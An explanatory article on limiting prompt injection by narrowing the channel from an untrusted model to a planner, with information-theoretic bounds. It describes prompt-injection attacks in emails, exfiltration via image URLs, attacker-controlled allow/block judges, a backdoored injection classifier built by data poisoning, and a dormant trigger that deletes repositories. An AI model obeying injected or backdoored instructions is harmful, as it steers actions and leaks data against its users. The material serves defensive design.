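# Narrow output channels as a limit on adversarial influence in AI systems

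## What is a narrow output channel, and why would its width matter for safety?

A narrow output channel is an interface through which one part of a computer system can send another part only a small number of different messages. This matters in AI because many systems contain a part that nobody can fully trust. It may read text that an attacker wrote, or it may be a model whose own behaviour is in doubt. Other parts of the same system can send messages, spend money or open private files. A designer who cannot make the untrusted part reliable can still limit how much information it can send to the rest, and bits are the natural unit for that limit. The method is older than language models, and people have since proposed it for ordinary office assistants and for very capable AIs that would answer questions in a word or two.

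### An email assistant built from two models

An assistant that manages someone's email and calendar might contain two language models. The quarantined model reads incoming mail, which anyone can send, and has no tools. The planner decides what the assistant does and can send messages and edit the calendar, but it never reads the mail. Ordinary software passes data between the two. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) and warned designers to expect that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment".

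The user now asks the assistant to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The task comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which describes FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft. To carry out the task, the planner needs information about the emails from the quarantined model, and the designer has to decide what form that information may take.

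One option is free text. Normally, the quarantined model writes back that Alice would like to meet on Friday at 3pm with Charlie. But if an attacker sent one of the three emails and the quarantined model follows instructions in it, the reply can be anything, including a request to forward every password-reset email to an outside address before scheduling the meeting. The planner is also a language model, so it may well comply. Willison warns that the first model's output can carry an attack into the second in this way.

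The other option is to have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to the question "Is there a meeting request?" An attacker who controls the model can still make it give the wrong answer, so the planner starts creating an event nobody asked for or fails to create one that somebody did. But the attacker cannot use a yes or no to send the planner an instruction such as "forward the password resets".

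The event's date, time and guest list also come from the mail. In FIDES, a second query extracts them into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The one-bit answer therefore limits what the attacker can tell the planner, but the attacker could still get a false time or an extra guest into the calendar unless another rule blocks it.

A width of zero is the safest, but it is too small for many useful tasks. It is enough for copying the user's three latest emails into a chat message, because the planner can choose every step without knowing what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. The meeting task is data dependent, because the right next step differs from one mailbox to another, and a planner that learns nothing cannot do it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed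 Privilege Separation*, give the example of an agent that repairs software but may not see any of the bug reports, since strangers write them. In a project with thousands of files, it can only guess what to fix. They propose letting through a few harmless-looking facts, such as the kind of bug and the line number.

### Counting what can pass

A *component* is any part of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. Models, tools, programs and human users are all components. A *channel* is any path by which one component's behaviour can affect another, whether or not anyone designed it to. An *untrusted component* is one that we assume will do whatever an attacker would want. This assumption covers the worst case, even though the quarantined model may behave perfectly on nearly every email it reads.

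A *bit* is the amount of information in a choice between two possibilities. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry. A noiseless channel, where every message arrives exactly as sent, has a capacity of log2 N bits when there are N possible messages, so doubling N adds one bit. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight options can carry at most 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

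| What the planner may receive | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three tasks (schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, forward the email) | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500 | about 1,660 bits |

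Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write. Only a small share of the 10^500 strings in the last row are sensible English. But the attacker can also use strings that aren't, and even the sensible share is large enough to include many possible instructions.

Capacity is a maximum, and the channel usually carries far less information. If hardly any emails ask for a meeting, a "no" gives the planner almost no new information. The maximum is still the right figure for safety, because the attacker chooses the message. Counting only two possible messages also assumes that the planner receives nothing but the yes or no. If the planner can detect how long the answer took, or can receive an error message instead of an answer, there are more than two possible messages.

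Two arguments for restricting answers often lead to the same interface. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number or a true/false value cannot hijack the planner because values of those types cannot hold an instruction. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information each can carry, from true/false at the bottom, through a fixed list of options, to free text at the top. The two arguments give different results for a whole number with no upper limit. It is not an instruction, but it can carry unlimited information, so a sender and receiver who agreed on a code could pass an entire book in one.

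### Why instructions in an email can work at all

The attack on the email assistant is a *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. The name dates from 2022, according to David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

The cause is how applications feed text to language models. In the notation of Jacob and colleagues, an application joins the developer's prompt p to the outside data d and computes F(p || d), where F is the model and the double bar means joining end to end. The model receives a single string, with no marker that the model must respect between the instructions and the data. David C similarly notes that there is only a "next token" to predict from all the text so far.

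Programmers have mostly fixed a similar weakness in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web page field meant for a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the contents of the field to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats them as commands. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an earlier example, the American telephone network of the 1960s. Playing a 2,600 hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls, because the control signals travelled on the same line as the voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the problem ended only when a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate line in the 1980s.

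Language models have no equivalent of that second line so far. Schneier thinks someone may find one eventually, but points out that models are useful because their behaviour depends on what they read. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that developers should put their effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. A yes/no interface is one such safeguard. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the answer is one of the two permitted words and discard anything else, without having to detect suspicious emails.

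Attackers already send such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings from the security company Barracuda. One phishing message contained a password-protected attachment aimed at the human recipient and hidden text aimed at the AI assistant summarising the inbox. The hidden text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another case, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

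Test results give a better idea of how often injections succeed, though they vary a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in more than 271,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which made the task easier, but the model had to both take a harmful action and conceal it, which made the task harder. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an AI judge rated 19.6% of attack runs as compromised. More capable models did not reliably do better on this benchmark. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

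The best recent figures are much lower. As The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts got through 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This improvement makes every design safer, but the figures cover only the attacks that the testers tried, and even a low success rate can be enough for someone who emails a million inboxes. The yes/no interface doesn't rely on a low success rate, because the quarantined model can only answer yes or no even if the injection works every time.

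### Steering in, leaking out

An attacker might want to make the assistant take an action, such as creating an event, sending a message or deleting mail, or might want to learn what is in the mailbox. Security engineers treat these as threats to two separate properties, *integrity*, which concerns how far untrusted input can steer a system's actions, and *confidentiality*, which concerns how far secrets can flow out of it.

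FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one recording whether it came from a trusted source and the other recording who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. One rule then blocks important actions that depend on untrusted data, and another blocks messages to anyone who lacks permission to read their contents.

Real attacks tend to use both directions, steering the model first so that it then leaks data. Willison describes an injected instruction to search the user's email for password resets, encode the results, and show the user an image whose web address contains the encoded text. Displaying the image sends that address, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

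The same bit count also limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose that whenever the quarantined model answers yes, the planner sends the same stock reply to all three senders. An attacker writes an email telling the quarantined model to answer yes only if one of the other messages mentions a job offer. By watching for the reply, the attacker learns whether there is a job offer, which is one bit. If the quarantined model could write the reply itself, the attacker might receive the offer letter. The one-bit limit applies to both steering and spying because log2 N depends on the number of possible messages, not their meaning. Costa and colleagues likewise observe that low-capacity outputs are less useful both for delivering an injection and for carrying data out.

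### Confinement, and the price of a bit per second

Lampson (1973) studied the leaking half of the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to make sure it does not pass the data to the service's owner. The service could use files or messages, but other routes are harder to spot. It can encode data in the bill, which its owner has to see. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can measure the slowdown. That last channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will get information through if there is any nonzero effect, however small.

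Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He dismissed this as impractical, much as a planner that learns nothing about the mail would be. Restricting the format of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. Lampson also described covert channels, his name for channels that nobody had intended to carry information. He suggested that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could limit the capacity of these channels instead of closing them.

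The US Department of Defense (1985) later put numbers on this compromise in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of its criteria for judging secure computers, usually known as the Orange Book. The guideline classifies more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and where possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Even a channel of 1 bit per second can leak about 10,800 characters of plain text in a day, or several pages.

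An email assistant that asks its yes/no question a hundred times a day passes 100 bits a day, roughly a thousandth of what the guideline would accept. But this comparison makes the assistant look safer than it is. The guideline deals with leaks, where each extra bit reveals another fragment of a secret, whereas a single bit that reaches the planner can trigger an action immediately.

Lampson noted that a service might leak data or might "not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program. He thought it less insidious than a leak, because wrong results leave the customer with evidence and a leak usually leaves none. Prompt injection has made it much more pressing, and nobody can yet certify a language model. A narrow channel limits what can happen when someone fools the quarantined model, but the model remains just as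 easy to fool.

That limit follows from the number of possible messages. If we hold fixed the user's request, the planner and everything else the planner can see, and ignore chance variation in its output, then what the planner does next depends only on the message it receives. With two possible messages, an attacker can choose between at most two courses of action, and with N messages, at most N. Formal measures of influence make this count precise.

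Costa and colleagues rely on this when they suggest that a security policy may let a true/false answer drawn from untrusted mail decide whether the planner creates an event, since the untrusted text then has 1 bit of influence. They call a lone true/false value "unlikely" to lead to a prompt injection, and they leave the policy to whoever runs the system. One bit lets the untrusted text choose between only two courses of action, but whether both are tolerable depends on what the planner does when the answer is yes, since an unwanted calendar entry is a much smaller problem than an unwanted payment.

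## What does a limit of k bits prove?

To use a limit in bits, a designer has to know how much control an attacker has over each value in a system. Standard security tools measure this only roughly, because they record whether an attacker's data has affected a value but not how much the attacker can change it.

### Measuring an attacker's influence

*Taint tracking* marks all data from an untrusted source as tainted, along with whatever the program computes from it. The trust label in FIDES works the same way. The tool raises an alarm if a tainted value appears where an attacker's data should never be, such as in the memory address that the program will jump to next.

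A taint-tracking tool marks each value as either tainted or clean, so it can't distinguish a little control from a lot. Suppose a program tests an attacker's input and then sets a 32-bit variable to one of two constants that the programmer chose. All 32 bits depend on the input, so a tool that tracks this kind of dependence marks them all as tainted, just as it would if the attacker had supplied the number directly. Many tools avoid such false alarms by tracking only copying and arithmetic, not tests. They mark the variable as clean, but they also miss an attacker who passes an entire number through a series of tests, one bit at a time.

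*Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) replaced the tainted-or-clean label with a number. It defines *influence* as the log2 of the number of different values an attacker can cause an output to take. The variable with two possible constants has an influence of log2 2 = 1 bit. In another of the paper's examples, a program adds the input to a fixed base address if the input is below 16, and otherwise uses the base address alone. The attacker can send any of about four billion 32-bit numbers, but the result has only 16 possible values, so the influence is 4 bits.

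They then tried the measure on real network servers, where taint tracking sometimes raises false alarms. For example, it may flag a server that uses the type of a request to pick one of its own functions from a table. The largest legitimate influence they measured was 4.17 bits, or 18 possible values. The smallest influence in an attack was about 26 bits, or 67 million values. Any threshold between the two would have separated attacks from normal behaviour in this test. An influence of 4 bits could still be harmful, since one of the 18 functions might be dangerous.

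Counting the possible values is easy for a declared yes/no answer and hard for a large program. *Scalable Approximation of Quantitative Information Flow in Programs*, by Biondi, Enescu and colleagues, describes the usual method. One tool turns the program into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to possible runs, and another counts the distinct outputs among those solutions. The paper describes earlier results by Newsome and colleagues, on programs of up to a million lines, as very coarse. Its own tool, ApproxFlow, only estimates the count, but the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count, so an estimate that is twice the true count adds just one bit. ApproxFlow measured the leak in Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that let strangers read a server's memory.

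ApproxFlow follows each loop for a limited number of rounds, 32 by default, so it can miss outputs that appear later and report too low a figure. A safety argument needs a figure that errs on the high side. Some other tools provide one by treating the program as a network of pipes and bounding the flow through it, with some loss of precision. A yes/no interface avoids most of this work because the designer knows the number of possible outputs without analysing the language model that produced the answer.

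### Steering as leakage in reverse

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, approach the same problem from the study of leaks. They define *contamination* as the amount of information a user learns about a program's untrusted inputs by observing its trusted inputs and outputs. In symbols, it is

I(untrusted inputs ; trusted outputs | trusted inputs),

where I stands for *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means that the user already knows what follows it. If we replace "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public", we get the standard formula for leakage.

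Their smallest example has two input bits, one from the attacker and one from the user. The program outputs the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A user who knows their own bit can work out the attacker's bit from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit.

The same program also destroys information. If the attacker picks a bit at random, someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the user's bit. Clarkson and Schneider call this loss *suppression* and show that it can occur separately from contamination. A program that outputs the user's value and the attacker's value side by side has contamination but no suppression, because the user's value can still be read from the output. A program that adds random noise has suppression even without an attacker.

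In the email assistant, a false yes or no causes at most 1 bit of contamination, but it can prevent the planner from learning whether anyone asked for a meeting. A capacity limit restricts how much an attacker can add, but does not ensure that the true answer gets through.

Contamination is an average that depends on how often the attacker sends each input, while influence doesn't depend on those frequencies. For example, an attacker who can produce eight different outputs but nearly always produces the same one has 3 bits of influence but causes contamination close to zero. If a program makes no random choices and its trusted inputs are fixed, influence equals the highest contamination the attacker could achieve by changing how often they send each input.

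### Testing every message

With a limit of k bits, the planner can receive at most 2^k different messages. If everything else that affects the planner stays fixed, a tester can try every message and see what the planner does. At ten seconds a run, a single machine would need 20 seconds for one bit (2 runs), just under three hours for 10 bits (1,024 runs) and about four months for 20 bits (1,048,576 runs). With 100 tokens of free text, there are far too many possible messages to test them all.

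Such a test does not require anyone to imagine the attack, because running the planner on both yes and no covers every answer an attacker could give.

The requirement that everything else stay fixed is hard to meet. The planner also sees the user's request, the calendar and the date, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. A test with one day's calendar therefore doesn't prove anything about how the planner will behave the next day.

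One way around this is to run the test at the moment of use. Before giving the planner the real answer, the system runs the planner once on yes and once on no, with the actual calendar and the same random choices, and checks both plans. If both are acceptable, the quarantined model can only choose between them. The planner has to run twice for a one-bit answer and 1,024 times for a ten-bit answer.

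The check still needs a person or a program that can recognise an unacceptable plan. It also has to cover every channel, including the event details that the meeting task copies from the mail into the calendar. Those details can take far more than two values.

### The 2^k bound

When there are too many situations to test individually, a designer can still limit how often an attack succeeds. Suppose that for each possible message, the planner has at most a probability p of doing something harmful when the message is chosen without seeing the calendar, the other mail or the planner's random choices. Then an attacker limited to k bits has at most a 2^k × p probability of causing harm, even if they see all of these before choosing a message.

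To prove this, number the possible messages from 1 to N, where N is at most 2^k. Let B1 be the event that the situation is one in which message 1 would cause harm, B2 the same for message 2, and so on. By assumption, each of these events has a chance of at most p. However the attacker chooses, the planner receives one of the N messages, so harm can happen only if at least one of the N events happens. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the *union bound*. Therefore

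P(harm) ≤ P(B1 or B2 or … or BN) ≤ P(B1) + P(B2) + … + P(BN) ≤ N × p ≤ 2^k × p.

The proof holds however the attacker picks the message, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the planner's weights and can predict its random choices.

| Width of the channel | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |
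| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion |
| 20 bits | no limit | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 30 bits | no limit | no limit | about 1 in 1,000 |

Each additional bit doubles the bound, and ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand. "No limit" means the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information about the attacker's chance. If p is one in a million, this happens at 20 bits.

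The real chance of harm may be much lower than the bound. If the same rare fault in the planner makes every message harmful, the events B1 to BN coincide, and the attacker gains almost nothing from choosing the message. The bound is exact when each situation makes a different message harmful, for example when the message is a guess at a random password that the attacker already knows.

The value of p needs evidence too. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. The proof only uses the sum of the chances over all 1,024 messages, so only their average has to be below p. The tester can therefore pick a message at random for each run, and needs about three million harmless runs in total instead of three million for each message.

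Those runs have to resemble the situations in which people will use the assistant, and the attacker must be able to influence those situations only through the message. An attacker who can also wait for the most favourable of 30 days has 30 sets of events to exploit, so the bound becomes 30 × 2^k × p.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same inequality for a data analysis problem with no attacker. Analysts often look at some results from a dataset before deciding what to test next on the same data. This can lead to *overfitting*, where the analyst finds a pattern that exists only in that sample. A method may give a wrong result on only a small fraction p of datasets, but that error rate is guaranteed only if the analyst chose the method before seeing the data.

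Dwork and colleagues count the bits the analyst has seen. If the earlier results fit into k bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2^k different next analyses, and the chance that the chosen one goes wrong is at most 2^k × p. The dataset corresponds to the situation in the email assistant, the earlier results to the quarantined model's answer, and the next analysis to the planner. The proof requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. The analyst is usually honest, but the proof also holds for a malicious one, because it depends only on how many results were possible.

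### What an observer can gain

Now suppose the attacker is trying to learn a secret by watching a k-bit output. The user's mailbox contains a random four-digit code, and an attacker who sees nothing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Receiving a message about the code improves the attacker's chance, but only by a limited amount.

Suppose an attacker sees one of N possible messages and then guesses correctly with chance q. Someone who sees nothing could imitate this attacker by picking one of the N messages at random and guessing as the attacker would. The picked message matches the real one with a chance of 1 in N, so this blind guesser is right with a chance of at least q/N. So q is at most N times the best blind chance. One bit can raise the chance of guessing the code to 2 in 10,000, ten bits can raise it to about 10%, and fourteen bits are enough to reveal the code completely.

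Many attackers need only part of the secret, and some can try several guesses. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) covers these cases with a *gain function*, which assigns a value to each guess for each secret. The imitation argument works for any gain function that is never negative. If a wrong guess could have a negative gain, the losses from the blind guesser's many mismatches might cancel the benefit of the occasional match.

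The general result uses *min-capacity*. Seeing a channel's output can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try by some factor, and min-capacity is the log2 of the largest such factor over all prior beliefs. Alvim and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, which they call the Miracle Theorem, that the same factor limits how much the output can multiply the attacker's expected gain, for every non-negative gain function and every set of prior beliefs. Min-capacity equals the log2 of a sum with one term for each possible output, which is the highest probability with which any secret produces that output. No term exceeds 1, so for a channel with 2^k possible outputs the sum is at most 2^k and the min-capacity is at most k bits.

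One of their examples is an imperfect cancer test, which is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 7% of people who don't. The highest probability of a positive result is 0.90 and the highest probability of a negative result is 0.93. These add up to 1.83, which gives a min-capacity of about 0.87 bits. The test's errors keep this below the one bit that two outputs could carry.

If one person in 125 has cancer, the best single guess about anyone is "no cancer", even after a positive test result. An attacker who only counts correct guesses therefore does no better after seeing the result. But a positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which could matter a great deal to an insurer. If an attacker values finding a case 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, seeing the result multiplies their expected gain by the full factor of 1.83. A designer rarely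 knows which of these attackers to expect, but min-capacity bounds the increase for both.

The theorem limits the factor by which an attacker's chance of guessing a secret can rise, but the same factor can mean very different amounts of harm. Alvim and colleagues consider 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2^-10,000 to 2^-9,990, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one password, for a user the attacker chooses, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. Whether 10 bits is a safe limit therefore depends on how hard the secret was to guess before the leak.

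The same program shows how min-capacity can give a tighter bound than counting possible outputs. Its output includes the user's number as well as the password, so it has 1,024,000 possible values, or almost 20 bits. The program's min-capacity is only 10 bits, because the random choice of user carries no information about the passwords.

Attackers can also combine an output with facts from elsewhere. If someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, statistics about Lithuanian women reveal his height. Alvim and colleagues take this example from work on database privacy. They prove that a channel's capacity still limits how much an attacker can gain from the output, whatever connections the attacker knows about.

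*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a similar measure, *maximal leakage*. It is the largest factor by which seeing an output can improve the chance of guessing any function of the secret, such as its first digit or whether it is even. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) applies this measure to the overfitting problem and derives a bound in which the number of possible outputs again multiplies the chance of a bad event. The leakage guarantee and the 2^k bound are closely related, because in both an attacker with N possible messages is at most N times as likely to succeed as one who acts blindly.

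The choice of measure affects how much a designer can prove. Dwork and colleagues also developed *approximate max-information*, which can combine limits on output length with methods that add noise for privacy. They note that it gives a weaker bound for output length alone, 2 × √(2^k × p). For ten bits and p at one in a million, this is about 6%, compared with 0.1% from the direct proof.

### Why average information is the wrong measure for rare disasters

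Information theory usually measures a channel by the average information it carries per use. A faulty filter between the quarantined model and the planner might normally block everything but, at random, let through a million-bit message once in a million uses. On average, it would pass about one bit per use, the same as a yes/no answer.

A million bits can hold about 125,000 characters of text, which is more than enough for any injection. If the filter handled ten million messages a day, it would fail about ten times a day. Shannon's capacity, the standard measure in communications engineering, is also about one bit here, because it takes the highest average over everything the sender might do, and nothing the sender does can make the filter fail more often. The min-capacity is about 999,980 bits. The one-in-a-million chance of failure reduces it by only 20 bits from the full million, because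 2^20 is about a million.

The two measures also lead to very different safety guarantees. Suppose again that any message fixed in advance causes harm with a chance of at most one in a million. If the channel has only two possible messages, an attacker's chance is at most two in a million. If all we know is that the channel carries one bit of information on average, a lemma in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the limit

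P(harm) ≤ (I + ln 2) / ln(1/p),

where I is the mutual information in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms in which one bit is about 0.69. This comes to about 10%. Even if the designer makes the planner a million times safer, so that p is one in a trillion, the limit falls only to about 5%.

A better proof could not bring these figures close to two in a million, the limit for a true two-message channel. Dwork and colleagues point out that with k bits of mutual information, the chance of a bad event can be as high as k / (2 × log2(1/p)). For one bit and p at one in a million, that is 2.5%, more than ten thousand times the two-message limit.

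Averages are misleading for secrets in the same way. Suppose a program publishes an entire 1,000-bit encryption key on one run in eight, and nothing on the others. After any given run, the attacker has a one in eight chance of holding the whole key, even though the average leak is 125 bits, which appears to leave 875 bits unknown.

An average is more useful when harm builds up gradually, as in a slow leak of many records of similar value. Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination for a single run of a program, and suggest that a monitor could use this measure to limit contamination during the run. In the faulty-filter example, single-run contamination would be a million bits on the run where the filter failed.

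### Adding up many messages

If each message carries at most k bits, n messages carry at most nk bits, because there are at most (2^k)^n = 2^(nk) possible sequences. For example, the answers to an assistant's ten yes/no questions carry at most 10 bits. This limit holds even if the attacker chooses each answer based on the earlier ones. Dwork and colleagues prove this for a series of analyses in which each step may depend on all previous results. The number of possible outcomes for the whole series is at most the product of the numbers of possible results at each step.

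For n answers of k bits each, the 2^k bound becomes 2^(nk) × p, where p is the highest chance of harm from any *sequence* of answers fixed in advance. If p is one in a million, the bound is about one in a thousand after ten yes/no questions. After twenty it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the chance of harm. The number of sequences to test grows at the same rate, and twenty yes/no answers can form more than a million.

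The total of nk bits is a maximum, and messages that repeat information carry less. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, the attacker fixes one secret number, and the user runs a program that shows selected bits of it. The first run shows the last bit and the second shows the last two. Adding the counts from both runs gives 3 bits of contamination, but the user has learned only 2, because the last bit appeared twice.

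A designer can also reduce the total by restricting which sequences may occur. Dwork and colleagues do this in a method called SparseValidate, which answers an analyst's yes/no questions about reserved data. If nearly all the answers are the same, a short description can record the whole exchange. For the email assistant, the designer could allow 100 questions a day but stop after the second yes. That leaves 1 sequence with no yes, 100 with one and 4,950 with two. These 5,051 possibilities amount to about 12.3 bits instead of 100, and with p at one in a million, the attacker's chance of causing harm is at most about 0.5%. However, an attacker can use up the two yeses early and stop the assistant from working for the rest of the day.

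Another option is to discard each answer after use, so that nothing carries over. The number of sequences matters only because the planner's later actions may depend on all the earlier answers. Without that dependence, any harm has to come from a single answer in a single situation. There are n × 2^k such cases, so the union bound is n × 2^k × p, where p is again the chance of harm from one fixed answer. For 100 yes/no questions and p at one in a million, this is 0.02%, whereas the bound for sequences is above 100% and therefore useless. But clearing the planner's memory is not enough, because answers can also carry over through other records, such as a calendar entry that a yes creates on Monday and the planner reads on Tuesday.

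## Can a very small message still do great harm?

The 2^k bound limits how much more likely an attacker is to succeed, but not how much damage a success does. A password, for example, takes a second to type but gives whoever types it access to everything it protects.

### A 50-bit password on a million-bit channel

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked on the forum LessWrong how much more control over the world someone can gain by observing a little more of it. He measured control in *bits of optimization*, which he defined by imagining a person who receives a random goal and acts to achieve it. If an onlooker could learn a lot about the goal from the outcome alone, the person must have had a lot of control. The number of bits the onlooker could learn is the number of bits of optimization. Wentworth conjectured that n extra bits of observation allow at most n extra bits of optimization.

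This holds for a lamp with two switches that is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. If someone has secretly set one switch at random, the person at the other switch has no control over the lamp, because it will be on half the time whichever position they choose. Looking at the hidden switch gives that person one bit of information and one bit of control.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel can carry a message of a million bits, but only if the sender attaches the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise it outputs zero. A sender who has to guess gets through once in 2^50 attempts, or about once in a million billion, so on average the channel carries

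2^-50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2^-30 bits,

which is about a billionth of a bit per use. A sender who knows the password can send the full million bits. Learning 50 bits has therefore multiplied what the sender can send by about 2^50, when the conjecture allowed an increase of only 50 bits.

The 2^k bound allows this, because the sender's chance of getting through has risen from 2^-50 to 1, a factor of 2^50. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the message behind the password, so that message could be a billion bits long.

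Even a one-bit password has this effect. Someone who guesses it gets through half the time and sends about 500,000 bits on average, so learning the password lets them send about 500,000 more on average. The gain would be larger with a longer message. The LessWrong user dr s (2023) therefore answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many" in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*.

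One reply to that post objected that the power was already there. Whoever built a button that opens many doors at once had already reduced the possible futures to two, and the person who presses it only chooses between them, which is one bit of control. On this view, the million bits of control come from the builder of the lock, not the 50-bit password. In the discussion, dr s agreed that a little knowledge can achieve a lot only where the world is already set up for it, and added that the user of a lock also needs some knowledge of how it works. But that knowledge can be brief, since a thief with a stolen bank password doesn't need the bank's source code.

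Someone who is robbed won't care who made it possible for a small message to do so much harm. But the objection is useful to a designer, who builds the planner and decides what each answer will trigger.

### The worst outcome the receiver allows

A k-bit limit restricts an attacker to choosing among outcomes that the receiver already allows. If h(m) is the harm that follows when the receiver gets message m, then an attacker who controls the message can cause

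max h(m), taken over all the messages the channel permits.

Narrowing a channel reduces the worst-case harm if it removes the most dangerous message, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| What the message decides | Capacity | The worst an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to file an email under "Newsletters" | 1 bit | Move an important email to a folder where the user may not look |
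| Whether to pay a $2 million invoice | 1 bit | Send $2 million to a fraudster |
| Which of 16.7 million colours to give an entry in a private calendar | 24 bits | Make the calendar ugly |

The payment decision can't use fewer than one bit, so any improvement has to come from changing what a yes does. The company could let the assistant pay only bank accounts that a person has already approved, let it pay no more than $500 without asking a person, or schedule the payment for the next day so that someone has time to cancel it. The $500 limit also needs a cap on the daily total, since a hundred false invoices at $500 each would still cost $50,000.

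The designer also has to examine answers that look harmless. In the filing example, the email might be a bank's warning about a suspicious transfer, and the attacker may only need the user to miss it for a day. If a yes/no question asks whether to raise an alarm, the dangerous answer is "no", because it triggers no action.

### When a model's verdict decides what happens next

In some systems, an agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, and a language model acting as a judge replies "allow" or "block". The verdict is one bit, but it works like the password in Wentworth's example, because an "allow" releases the whole proposed action. Allowing an email with a million-bit attachment lets a million bits leave the system.

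The harm from a false verdict therefore depends on who controls the proposal. An attacker who controls only the judge can block useful actions or let the agent's honest mistakes through. An attacker who also controls the agent can write the email and then approve it. An attacker could realistically control both, because the judge often reads the same untrusted text as the agent and a single injected email may reach both. In that case, the designer should count the capacity of the action that the verdict approves as well as the capacity of the verdict itself.

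Before a judge is used, an attacker can also give it a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in a classifier that detects prompt injections. With 19 poisoned examples in the training data, the attack worked about half the time. With 23, or 4.2% of the data, it worked more than 90% of the time. Even with 50, the classifier's results on its standard test were statistically no different from those of a clean one. A judge like this would pass its evaluation and then output "allow" for emails that contain the trigger.

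### A signal arranged in advance

A tiny message can set off elaborate behavior if the receiver has a backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls this the Order 66 scenario, after a short command in the Star Wars films that activates a hidden condition in a trusted army. In his example, a company runs the same agent on its developers' laptops and its cloud servers. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a dormant rule to delete every code repository and backup within reach when certain terms appear together. Months later, someone puts those terms in a routine-looking email, which triggers the rule when the agents read it.

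A single bit can be enough to trigger the attack, because the dormant rule already contains the instructions. Matsuoka points out that the person who sends the trigger doesn't have to be the one who planted the rule, and that the rule can be in the model's weights, its stored memory, or the software around it.

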